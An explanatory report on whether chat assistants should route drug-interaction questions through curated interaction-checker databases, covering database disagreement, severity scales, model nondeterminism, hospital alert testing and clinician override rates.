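# Should chat assistants route drug combination questions through deterministic interaction checkers?

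## What are interaction checkers, and what would routing a chat question through one mean?

A drug interaction occurs when one substance changes the effect or blood level of another. Interaction checkers are programs that look up a list of drugs in a curated database and return the recorded interactions, each with a severity rating. Hospitals and pharmacies have relied on them for decades. People now ask the same questions of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which usually answer from what their language model learned in training. Routing means sending such a question, or just the drug names in it, to an interaction checker before the assistant answers.

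In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason and 22% use them to learn about treatments (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT, and that seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours, when a pharmacist may be hard to reach. Neither source counts questions about drug combinations separately. Older people are the most likely to take several medicines, but only 17% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30.

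### One question, with and without a database

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a headache and asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe.

An assistant that answers from memory generates its reply from patterns in its training text. Its reply about this pair will probably be right, because a lot of text discusses it. But the assistant doesn't look anything up, so its reply has no dated source. The assistant answers questions about obscure pairs the same way.

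An assistant that consults a database first uses software to pick out the drug names and map them to standard identifiers. This step, called name normalisation, has to handle brand names, misspellings and slang. Nurofen Plus, the subject of the NHS's *Taking ibuprofen and codeine with other medicines and herbal supplements*, contains two drugs, so a warfarin patient who types that brand name is asking about three. The Medical Letter's *Drug Interactions*, the guide to one American checker, warns that the program does not always list the brand names of combination products.

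Once the software has the drug names, it looks up the pair. Queensland Health's *Warfarin drug interactions*, a table for clinicians that draws on the commercial database Micromedex, shows roughly what the software returns. The entry for warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, the class that includes ibuprofen, lists an increased bleeding risk, an additive effect on clotting, no effect on INR, a severity of "Major" and an evidence grade of C. The assistant then uses the returned entry to write its reply.

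A chat reply could easily omit two details in the entry. INR is the blood test clinicians use to monitor warfarin, so "no effect on INR" means the routine test will not reveal the extra risk. Grade C means the documentation is poor but pharmacology gives clinicians reason to suspect the interaction, or that the evidence is good for a similar drug. "Major" refers only to how bad the harm could be, not to how certain the interaction is.

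The entry also doesn't specify what to tell the person with the headache. Patient.info's *Can I take 200 and Warfarin together?*, written for the public, explains that the two drugs act on the blood in different ways and that ibuprofen can also irritate the stomach lining, which may then bleed. It tells readers on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen unless their doctor specifically says otherwise. The NHS page tells them to check with a pharmacist or doctor. These instructions are compatible but different, and a lookup doesn't determine which one to give.

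### Blood levels and added effects

Ibuprofen and warfarin interact mostly because their effects add up, which pharmacologists call a pharmacodynamic interaction. The textbook example is two sedatives, an opioid painkiller and a benzodiazepine tranquilliser. Each slows breathing, and together they slow it more than either does alone, even if neither changes the amount of the other in the blood.

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes another. Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, inhibits an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Simvastatin then builds up, which raises the risk of muscle damage. The British National Formulary (BNF), the standard prescribing reference in the UK, includes a special dosing instruction for people who take both.

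The distinction matters for routing because databases cover the two kinds unevenly. Researchers can measure a change in blood level directly, but they usually infer added effects from what each drug does alone, and there are far too many of these to list. Pharmaceutical Press' *How to use drug monographs to safely prescribe drugs in combination* (2026), from the BNF's publisher, describes the BNF's pharmacodynamic entries as theoretical and says that a message for every pair with similar side effects would not be feasible. A checker that finds nothing is therefore less reassuring about two sedating drugs than about two drugs that might compete for an enzyme.

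Checkers also work mainly on pairs. Eight drugs make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, and software can check all of them, which is a real advantage over human memory. But if four of the eight drugs each add a little to the same side effect, the checker has at best six separate entries for those pairs, and possibly none that looks alarming. The Medical Letter notes that reports of interactions among three or more drugs have begun to appear, and it mentions them in the discussion text of its entries.

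### What a record holds and who writes it

Editorial staff at publishers and data companies write the records. The Medical Letter bases its entries mainly on clinical reports and manufacturers' prescribing information, and it also includes interactions predicted from a drug's pharmacokinetics. A BNF entry covers what happens, what to do about it, how severe the result would be if nobody acted, and how strong the evidence is. Merative's *MDX Drug Interactions Policy*, which applies to Micromedex, adds onset (how soon the effect appears), the probable mechanism and reports from the literature.

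The severity rating is the part that a chat assistant could most easily act on. Lexicomp, a database that hospitals use widely, has one of the clearer scales. Wolters Kluwer, its owner, defines the grades by the response they call for:

| Lexicomp rating | Action | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| A | No known interaction | The data have not demonstrated an interaction |
| B | No action needed | The drugs may interact, with little or no evidence of clinical concern |
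| C | Monitor therapy | A significant interaction is possible, but benefits usually outweigh risks |
| D | Consider therapy modification | A clinician must weigh benefit and risk for the particular patient |
| X | Avoid combination | Risks usually outweigh benefits |

Even Lexicomp's definition of an X rating contains the word "usually". A D rating requires an assessment that someone alone with a phone cannot make. Many Lexicomp records also list "dependencies", factors such as kidney function, smoking, genetic make-up or the form of the medicine that can raise the risk or eliminate the interaction. A chat assistant has this information only if the user types it.

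Other publishers use different severity scales. Pharmacy Magazine's *BNF interactions update* lists mild, moderate, severe and unknown. Elsevier's support page *What are Drug Interaction Severity Ratings?* describes four levels, the highest of which includes every interaction that US prescribing information calls contraindicated, regardless of other clinical data. These scales don't convert exactly, and the databases often disagree about the same pair of drugs, so whoever builds a routing system has to choose which publisher's judgment to enforce. Much of the material is also meant for professionals. Pharmaceutical Press states that the information on MedicinesComplete, the platform that carries its interaction checker, is not suitable for patients or the general public. Elsevier, however, uses the same severity scale in its professional and consumer reports.

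### Why an assistant's answer can change

A checker is deterministic, meaning the same drugs and the same version of the database give the same result every time. *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy* screened cancer patients' medicines with Lexicomp and Medscape in July 2026. It notes that both databases change continuously and have no discrete version numbers, so it could report only the dates on which they were consulted. An operator who wants to reproduce last month's answer therefore needs a stored copy of the database record behind it.

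Language models' answers vary for other reasons. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The draw rarely changes the answer if the model puts nearly all the probability on a warning, but if the probability is split between "generally safe" and "generally not recommended", the same question can get either answer.

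Operators can turn off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models' output still varies at this setting. According to a passage from that post that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog, the main cause is that the load on the server varies. The server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. This creates tiny rounding differences that can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the replies differ from that point on.

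"Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "I'm on warfarin and my back is killing me, Advil ok?" are different inputs to a language model, but a checker receives the same two drug identifiers from both if the name normalisation works. Providers also update their models. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) used one fixed prompt at temperature zero for two weeks, but could not confirm that OpenAI had left the model unchanged during that time.

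This variation can affect quality as well as phrasing. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model reviewed the same patient records ten times, only 27 of 190 patients received reviews of highly consistent quality. A checker's consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a checker with no record for a dangerous pair will miss it every time.

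### How to score a method

Three measures recur in the evidence. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous combinations that a method flags. Specificity is the share of harmless combinations that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged combinations that are actually dangerous, which is what someone who receives a warning would most like to know.

The NHS study shows the arithmetic, though it scored patients with any kind of prescribing problem and not drug pairs. A clinician judged that 206 of 277 patients had a problem that called for action. The model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%. It left 59 of the other 71 alone, a specificity of 83%. It therefore raised 218 flags, of which 206 were right, and the positive predictive value was 94.5%. (The clinician could see the model's output while judging, which probably flattered it.)

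That last figure depends heavily on how common problems are. Normand and colleagues deliberately picked many high-risk patients, so about three in four had a problem. In a group where only 5 people in 100 have one, a method with the same sensitivity and specificity would still flag all 5, but it would also flag about 16 of the 95 who are fine, and the positive predictive value would drop to roughly 24%. A checker or model that looks excellent on a hospital ward can therefore produce mostly false alarms among the general public, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

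What counts as "truly dangerous" depends on the reference standard a study uses. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 30 studies of earlier systems and found that the standard was often expert opinion or a database such as Lexicomp. Ceylan and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5 with the interaction checker of UpToDate, a clinical reference service, and called the checker a comparator, not a gold standard. Sensitivity in this kind of test measures agreement with one publisher's list, so a model that correctly flags an interaction missing from the list is marked wrong.

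### Five ways to build the assistant

The designs under comparison differ in who decides whether a lookup happens and in what the model may do with the result.

With model judgment alone, the warfarin patient gets whatever the model generates, without any lookup. With optional lookup, the model can call a checker but doesn't have to. It might call one for an unfamiliar pair and skip it for ibuprofen and warfarin, where it is confident. Skipping the lookup is efficient when the model is right, but a checker is there to catch the cases where the model is confident and wrong. General web browsing is a less controlled version of this design, since the model may find a good page or a bad one.

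In forced lookup, software calls the checker whenever it detects a drug combination question, without leaving that choice to the model. It then passes the result to the model, which writes the reply. The reply can still understate the result. For example, the checker could return "Major" for ibuprofen with warfarin, and the model could still write that an occasional tablet is nothing to worry about.

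A hard gate is a forced lookup whose result the model may not contradict or soften. The model can still explain or translate a warning and ask about other medicines, but it cannot correct errors in the database or ratings that make no sense for the particular patient.

The remaining option is refusal, in which the assistant declines to judge the combination and sends the user to a pharmacist or doctor. An assistant that refuses cannot give a wrong verdict, but it doesn't help much when the pharmacy is shut, and some of the people it turns away will guess whether the combination is safe.

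### Who wants what

Companies that own drug databases have a commercial interest in assistants using them, because they sell the connection. HLTH's *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge* (2026) reports that First Databank, a large supplier, launched a service in April 2026 that lets AI systems query its data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside sources. An opinion article, Pharmacy Times' *Why Drug Information Infrastructure—Not Model Size—Will Define the Future*, makes a case that does not depend on this interest. It argues that even a highly capable model needs a live connection to a curated source, because drug information changes constantly and differs between jurisdictions.

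Ceylan and colleagues conclude that models may complement rule-based checkers but should not be used alone. They note that checkers can miss combinations outside their databases and handle context poorly. A model can explain a mechanism in prose, but it was unreliable at detecting interactions in their intensive-care test.

Normand and colleagues found that 86% of the 178 failures they catalogued in the NHS reviews were failures to handle context, and only 14% were factual errors. A lookup would fix some of the factual errors. For example, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of heart medicine, three times, and in one case implied that it was an opioid. In another case, the model correctly spotted an interaction between methotrexate and an anti-inflammatory painkiller, but then recommended withholding the methotrexate without accounting for the risk that a serious illness might relapse.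 A checker would have raised the same alert but wouldn't have corrected that advice. It is uncertain how far the 86% figure applies to chat. The model, an open one from August 2025, was reviewing entire medical records. A question about two named drugs is narrower, so plain factual errors might make up a larger share of the failures.

The closest precedent for refusal is legislation. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that some US states have barred apps from offering mental health and therapeutic decision-making, which could cover some questions about medicines depending on how a court reads "therapeutic". OpenAI has taken a milder approach. It says its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, look up recent research, hedge, and direct users to a professional when needed. The model still decides when to look something up and when to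 send the user elsewhere.

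## How reliably do interaction databases find dangerous combinations?

Routing drug combination questions through interaction checkers makes sense only if the checkers catch harmful combinations. Researchers have tested this by comparing databases with one another and by entering dangerous prescriptions into working hospital and pharmacy systems to see whether a warning appears. Both kinds of study have found large gaps, many of which start with how editors turn evidence into database records.

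### From a case report to a rule

An editor assessing a new pair of drugs usually works from case reports, trials and manufacturers' labels. A case report might describe a patient on warfarin who bled after starting an antibiotic, but the infection or a loss of appetite could also have contributed to the bleeding. In a typical trial, healthy volunteers take one drug alone and then with the other while researchers measure the change in blood level. The measurement is reliable, but the volunteers are mostly young and take no other drugs, so the editor still has to estimate what the same change would do to an 80-year-old with weak kidneys. Labels sometimes carry warnings about a whole class of drugs when researchers have studied only one of them.

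The editor then has to decide whether the evidence justifies an entry, whether the rule should extend to similar drugs, how bad the harm could be and what a clinician should do about it. Competent teams can read the same papers and disagree on any of these decisions. For example, levofloxacin, an antibiotic, and fluoxetine, an antidepressant, can each disturb the heart's rhythm. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found the pair in Lexicomp and Medscape but not in Micromedex, Epocrates or Drugs.com. A team might reasonably include such a pair because it wants every plausible added effect on record, or leave it out because it wants evidence of actual harm or worries about overloading clinicians with alerts.

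Databases can disagree even more about severity. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* had to align severity scales of four, five and six levels before comparing three databases that clinicians use in Switzerland. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work that attributes disagreements to different source material and different ways of grouping drugs into classes.

### The same drugs in different databases

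In *Assessing Consistency of Drug-Drug Interaction-Related Information Across Various Drug Information Resources* (2021), Shariff, Sridhar and colleagues looked up 50 drug pairs in eight references: five electronic ones, two textbooks and the British National Formulary. A panel of doctors and pharmacists had picked pairs common in the United Arab Emirates. One textbook listed 17 of the 50 pairs as interacting, while PEPID, an electronic reference for clinicians, listed 44.

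The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means all the sources always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. If sources agreed on 40% of pairs and chance alone would give 30%, kappa would be 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.14. Shariff and colleagues found a kappa of 0.174 for severity and 0.036 for advice on managing the interaction.

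These figures probably overstate the problem a little. The severity score treated "no interaction" and "not listed" as separate ratings, so it mixes disagreement about whether an interaction exists with disagreement about how severe it is. The management score counted only identical advice as agreement. The two textbooks also dated from 2010 and 2014.

One of the 50 pairs was captopril, a blood pressure drug, and digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic level is close to its effective one. Five references listed captopril as raising digoxin levels, and three listed no interaction. Shariff and colleagues treat the omission as a danger to patients, but the five-to-three split alone doesn't show which references were right.

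Current products don't do much better. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (May 2026) ran 130 real prescriptions for patients taking anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting, through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, a free public website. Together, the three databases flagged 1,143 different drug pairs. Of these, 799 (70%) appeared in only one database's results, and 107 (9%) appeared in all three. Drugs.com flagged the most, with 598 pairs, just over half the total. Many of the 1,143 pairs are presumably too minor to be dangerous.

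Even for the 107 shared pairs, the three databases gave the same severity for only 39. Micromedex rated 65 of them major, compared with 24 for Drugs.com and 17 for Lexicomp. Four examples show how the ratings and the advice can come apart:

| Pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac (painkiller) and rivaroxaban (anticoagulant) | Major, monitor | Minor, monitor | Moderate, monitor |
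| Amiodarone (heart-rhythm drug) and clopidogrel (prevents clots) | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, monitor |
| Atorvastatin (cholesterol drug) and dabigatran (anticoagulant) | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Minor, no action |
| Carbamazepine (epilepsy drug) and rivaroxaban | Major, avoid | Major, avoid | Major, avoid |

Diclofenac with rivaroxaban is a similar combination to ibuprofen with warfarin. The three databases rate its severity differently, from minor to major, but all give the same advice. An assistant that repeated only the severity would therefore give a different answer with each database. For amiodarone with clopidogrel, the advice itself ranges from "avoid" to "no action". Each database advised avoiding or replacing between 14 and 25 of the 107 pairs, but all three gave that advice for only two pairs.

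Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with six SSRIs, the most widely prescribed type of antidepressant. For each one, they listed every drug that any of five checkers recorded as interacting with it in July and August 2025. Each SSRI had between 1,084 and 1,206 interacting drugs across the five checkers, but only 12% to 20% of these appeared in all five. Micromedex rated more than 92% of its entries severe, while the most common rating in the other four was moderate. Three checkers rated the combination of the antibiotic clarithromycin and the antidepressant fluvoxamine severe, Lexicomp rated it moderate and Drugs.com rated it minor.

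How much interaction checkers disagree depends on the drugs. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug-Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* reports an overall kappa of about 0.35 between two checkers for heart medicines, but agreement within individual drug classes ranged from worse than chance to perfect.

There is some evidence that databases agree more about dangerous interactions than about minor ones. Six databases compared in *Potential Psychotropic and COVID-19 Drug Interactions* all gave their top ratings to the sedative midazolam with the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir. *Similarity and Consistency Assessment of Three Major Online Drug-Drug Interaction Resources* compared entire databases rather than samples. The BNF held 51,481 interacting pairs, Micromedex 65,446 and the French national list 38,037. Only 6,970 pairs appeared in all three,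 but pairs with a critical rating were more likely to appear in more than one.

For the antidepressant sertraline, Xu and colleagues counted 565 drugs that at least one of the five checkers rated as a severe interaction, but all five gave that rating to only six. Part of the gap arises because Micromedex uses the label liberally, rating 430 drugs severe. But Lexicomp rated only 57 severe, and the other four checkers all gave that rating to only six of those.

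Whether a patient is warned about an interaction can depend on which database is used. *Potential Drug Interactions in Adults Living in Manaus*, a study of 752 people in Brazil, found interactions in 43.8% of them with UpToDate and in 30.2% with Micromedex. At least one adult in eight would therefore have received a warning from UpToDate but not from Micromedex.

### Dangerous orders in hospital systems

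Researchers need a list of combinations already known to be dangerous to test a database's accuracy, because comparing databases with each other can't show which is right. *Performance Assessment of Software to Detect and Assist Prescribers* used a list of ten interactions involving antibiotics and other anti-infective drugs to test six checkers, and found significant differences in sensitivity.

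The largest test of this kind comes from the Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that employers founded to push hospitals towards safer care. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A hospital downloads a set of fictional patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its own records system. A clinician then orders the test medicines for them and writes down every warning. The hospital has six hours to finish. Almost all the scenarios come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't pass by reporting a warning for everything.

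Across 2,314 hospitals, the average score, which covers all kinds of prescribing error, such as allergies and excessive doses, rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. The clearest figure for interactions alone is in Classen, Longhurst and colleagues (2023), *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance*, which used results from 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018. Those hospitals' systems warned about 77.5% of the dangerous drug pairs. They did better on allergies (98%) and worse on drugs that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis (32%).

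Those results are now eight years old, and newer ones are hard to compare with them because Leapfrog merged interactions and duplicate prescriptions, such as two drugs of the same class, into a single category in 2021, according to Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for adult and general hospitals*. The latest national figure is the share of hospitals that met Leapfrog's standard for electronic ordering, which rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). However, Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets the pass mark at 60%, so a hospital can pass while its system misses four in ten common, serious prescribing errors.

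The rise is probably real, but part of it may be specific to the test. Chief Healthcare Executive describes a study of 1,183 hospitals in which those that received negative feedback on their scores improved by 8.44 percentage points more in the following year. Hospitals evidently adjust their systems in response to the test, but those adjustments may not help with combinations the test leaves out.

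The database is only one reason for the misses. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues point out that hospitals buy their records systems and drug-safety tools from separate suppliers and can set them up largely as they choose. For each of the nine leading records systems, at least one hospital achieved a perfect score, and the choice of supplier explained only about 10% of the variation in results. The 77.5% figure therefore measures installed systems, some of which may hold the right record but never display it. A chat operator that queried a complete database could do better, but it would also receive the low-value alerts that hospitals try to suppress. Clinicians already override most of the alerts they see.

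### Pharmacies

For *Ability of pharmacy clinical decision-support software to alert users* (2011), Saverno, Hines and colleagues visited 64 Arizona pharmacies in 2008 and 2009 and entered prescriptions for the same fictional patient at each. They concluded that many of the systems performed "less than optimally" on well-known interactions. The median negative predictive value, the share of unflagged pairs that are harmless, was 0.75, and the lowest was 0.38. At the median pharmacy, one in four of the pairs that produced no alert was a real interaction. Ordinary prescriptions contain a much smaller share of dangerous pairs than this test did, so unflagged pairs would more often be harmless in daily use.

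A later *Chicago Tribune* investigation, published in 2016, tested pharmacy software and staff together. A doctor wrote prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in and around Illinois. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 52% of the pharmacies failed the test. ProPublica's *The Breakthrough* gives a failure rate of 63% for CVS and almost a third for Walgreens. These rates don't separate cases where the software gave no alert from cases where a pharmacist dismissed one. A forced lookup has a similar weakness, because the model still writes the reply and could omit the alert.

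### What the rules leave out

The patients in Shareef and colleagues' study took an average of nearly nine drugs each, yet every interaction in the results was between two drugs. This is partly because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with each added drug. A database of 1,000 drugs has about half a million possible pairs, already far more than anyone has studied, and about 166 million possible groups of three.

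Some of those groups are dangerous, including the one doctors call the "triple whammy": a diuretic, a blood pressure drug such as captopril and an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen. The diuretic reduces the volume of fluid in the body. Captopril widens the vessels that carry blood out of the kidney's filters, and ibuprofen narrows the vessels that carry it in. The pressure in the filters can then fall so far that the kidneys suddenly stop working properly.

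The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) lists low-priority pairs that should not set off a warning, including captopril with hydrochlorothiazide (a common diuretic) and anti-inflammatory painkillers with diuretics of that type. This is sensible advice for each pair, because needless alerts wear clinicians out. But a system that follows it will display nothing for two of the three pairs in the triple whammy. Only captopril with the painkiller could still produce an alert, and that alert might not mention the diuretic.

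Most interaction rules also depend on drug names alone. Leapfrog's guidance classes interaction alerts as applying whenever someone orders the drugs, whoever the patient is. These rules don't account for when someone takes each drug. In one of Shareef and colleagues' examples, Drugs.com recommends adjusting the interval between doses of calcium carbonate (an antacid) and an iron supplement. Someone who already takes them hours apart will get the same alert as someone who swallows them together. The route can matter too, because a drug in a skin cream may barely reach the blood, but software that matches only the ingredient treats the cream like a tablet.

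A hospital study, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, examined 38,409 alerts of the highest severity from 2019 to 2021. It traced false alarms to an overly wide time window and to missing patient data, such as heart-rhythm measurements. Nearly half of the alerts were for one combination, a newer oral anticoagulant with an injected one. Doctors often switch patients from one to the other, so a wide time window would flag many people who never took both at once.

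Checkers can also miss dangerous combinations when they lack patient data. Kidney function determines how fast the body clears many drugs, so a combination that most people tolerate may be toxic for someone with kidney disease. Even with laboratory results on file, the hospital systems in the 2023 study by Classen and colleagues warned about only 52% of the orders that those results made dangerous.

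Xu and colleagues report that suppliers generally update their interaction checkers weekly, monthly or quarterly. A checker will keep returning the old result for a newly discovered interaction, with no sign that it is out of date, until an editor adds the interaction and the operator installs the new version.

### Two meanings of "no interaction found"

Shariff and colleagues marked a pair as "non-interacting" if a reference covered it and documented no interaction, and as "not listed" if the reference had no entry for it. A user could easily confuse the two. For the BNF, they marked 21 pairs as interacting, 26 as non-interacting and 3 as not listed. One of the three unlisted pairs was thioridazine, an antipsychotic, with duloxetine, an antidepressant that slows the breakdown of some other drugs.

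"Non-interacting" can mean that editors reviewed the evidence and dismissed the interaction, or that both drugs are in the database but no one has studied them together. If the program doesn't recognise one of the drugs, it can't check the pair at all. A screen that displays "no interactions found" in all of these cases gives users the same reassurance whether the result reflects a careful review or missing data.

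Drugs are missing from interaction databases often enough to matter. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* reports that 43 psychiatric medicines were missing from Drugs.com, one of three databases searched. The medicines missing from the databases included tiapride, which doctors use in alcohol withdrawal. Coverage of herbal products is even thinner. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, 104 of 120 interacting pairs appeared in only one of four databases.

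Researchers sometimes don't distinguish between "unknown" and "no known interaction". To compare two databases, *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients* puts both in a single category called "none". That does little harm in a table of agreement statistics, but in a chat reply it could lead a user to take a lack of information as permission to combine the drugs.

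### Choosing a database

A checker's consistency can make a missing record harder to notice, because the checker returns the same empty result every time. A user who asks a language model twice and gets different answers may become suspicious. But consistency also lets an operator reproduce the error, find the missing record and correct it for every later user.

The operator's choice of database also determines many of the answers users get. Suppose an assistant had a hard gate that told users to avoid any combination rated severe. Based on data from Xu and colleagues, the gate would block 430 drugs for someone on sertraline if the operator used Micromedex, and 57 if it used Lexicomp. The user would see a firm answer in both cases, with no way of knowing that another database gives a different one.

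Shareef and colleagues advise prescribers to consult several references instead of one. An operator could automate this, but would still need a rule for when the references disagree. Flagging every pair listed in any of their three databases would flag all 1,143 pairs, most of which appear in only one database. If all three had to agree, 91% of the pairs would be dropped. Some of those are trivial, but that doesn't make it safe to drop the rest.

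Another option is a shorter list. Leapfrog advises hospitals to reserve hard stops, which a prescriber cannot override, for the very few combinations whose risk always outweighs the benefit. Its example is sumatriptan, a migraine drug, taken with monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older type of antidepressant. Warfarin taken with the antibiotic Bactrim can cause serious bleeding, but Leapfrog recommends only an alert because a doctor can monitor the patient's blood. Someone asking a chatbot at home may have no doctor monitoring them, so even a list that experts drew up for hospitals would need to be reassessed to decide which combinations to block.

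## Why do clinicians override most interaction alerts, and do the alerts prevent harm?

Even a complete interaction database can prevent harm only if the person who sees the warning acts on it. In hospitals and clinics, that person is usually a doctor placing an order, and most of the time the doctor goes ahead despite the warning, which researchers call an override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is a November 2025 preprint that no journal appears to have published yet.

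Doctors may override four in five alerts because they ignore good warnings or because the software produces bad ones. If the warnings are good, a hard gate would give chat users a protection that hospital patients often miss. If they are bad, it would subject the public to warnings that professionals have good reason to dismiss. The preprint doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

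### When an override is the right decision

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected the reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts in 23 studies. One of the most common was that the doctor would monitor the patient. Other reasons were that the patient had already taken the two drugs together without trouble, or that there was no reasonable alternative. Clinicians also said that some alerts were wrong about the patient, because the medication list was out of date or because the way the drug was given made an interaction unlikely.

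For many alerts, including those rated C in Lexicomp, the database recommends monitoring. A doctor who keeps both drugs and orders a blood test has followed that advice, yet the software may still log an override. However, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it.

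Some listed interactions also make little measurable difference on a hospital ward. *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* examined hospital records for drugs that reportedly interact with vitamin K antagonists (anticoagulants such as warfarin) and found no statistically significant rise in risk with any of them. The paper does not dispute that the interactions exist. Inpatients on anticoagulants already run a high risk of bleeding or clotting, and staff who frequently test their blood can probably correct the dose before an interaction causes harm.

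Much of the rest is arithmetic. Take an illustrative set of 1,000 drug combinations, of which 20 are dangerous, and a checker with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| No alert | 2 | 784 | 786 |

Only 18 of the 214 alerts, about 8%, flag dangerous orders. A doctor who overrode all 214 would be right 92% of the time but would let those 18 orders through.

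Suppose two doctors each override 80% of these alerts, so that each overrides 171 and accepts 43. One reads carefully and accepts all 18 alerts that matter, plus 25 that don't. The other clicks at random and accepts only about 4 of the 18. The override rate can't distinguish between them. The random clicker also does well on the usual measure of quality, because only about 14 of the 171 overrides (8%) are inappropriate. A doctor can therefore have a low rate of inappropriate overrides and still miss most of the alerts that matter.

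The same arithmetic explains why people who design alerts worry so much about specificity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alerts that matter only from 8% to 9%, while a specificity of 95% would cut false alerts from 196 to 49 and raise the share to 27%.

### How many overrides are mistakes?

Poly and colleagues report that reviewers considered from 0% to 95% of interaction alert overrides appropriate, depending on the study. In one study of intensive care, clinicians overrode 92% of interaction alerts, and reviewers considered 82% of those overrides appropriate. In a study of outpatients, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts, but reviewers considered only 12% of the overrides appropriate.

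The spread may arise because each research team wrote its own criteria and looked at different alerts and patients. Careless judging doesn't explain it, because reviewers within the same study agreed closely, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. The setting may matter too. Intensive care staff can watch a patient's heart rhythm around the clock, so an override that is sensible there could be reckless for an outpatient who takes the tablets at home.

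The override rate depends on whether researchers count clicks inside the alert window or read the patient's chart to see if the doctor changed the order afterwards. A doctor might, for example, dismiss a warfarin alert and then lower the dose. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that used both methods. Reading the chart raised the measured acceptance rate from 26% to 41% in one, from 40% to 66% in another and from 18% to 47% in the third. But chart reading can overstate the effect of alerts, because it includes changes the doctor might have made anyway. Any studies behind the 79.8% figure that counted clicks probably overstate how often doctors disregard a warning.

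### Is it really fatigue?

The standard explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many unimportant warnings stop paying attention to the important ones. Hussain and colleagues trace the idea to research on aviation and nuclear power, where it was once called the "cry-wolf effect". They describe a 1997 plane crash that investigators attributed to this effect. Air traffic controllers had disabled a minimum-altitude alarm because it so often went off for no reason. Similarly, physicians in all the hospitals in the vitamin K antagonist study had asked for the alerts to be switched off before the research began.

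Researchers rarely measure fatigue directly, though. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. They found one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Most of the other reviews reported how many alerts appeared or how many of them doctors overrode. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

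The distinction matters because a hospital that misunderstands why doctors override alerts may choose the wrong remedy. If doctors were simply worn out, they would probably dismiss every kind of alert at about the same rate. Ray and colleagues point to a study of outpatients in which the rates differed a good deal between types. Interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, but doctors overrode some other types more often. Perhaps those doctors underestimated interactions in particular, or the alerts explained the severity badly. If so, cutting the number of alerts would risk removing warnings that patients need, and clearer wording would do more good.

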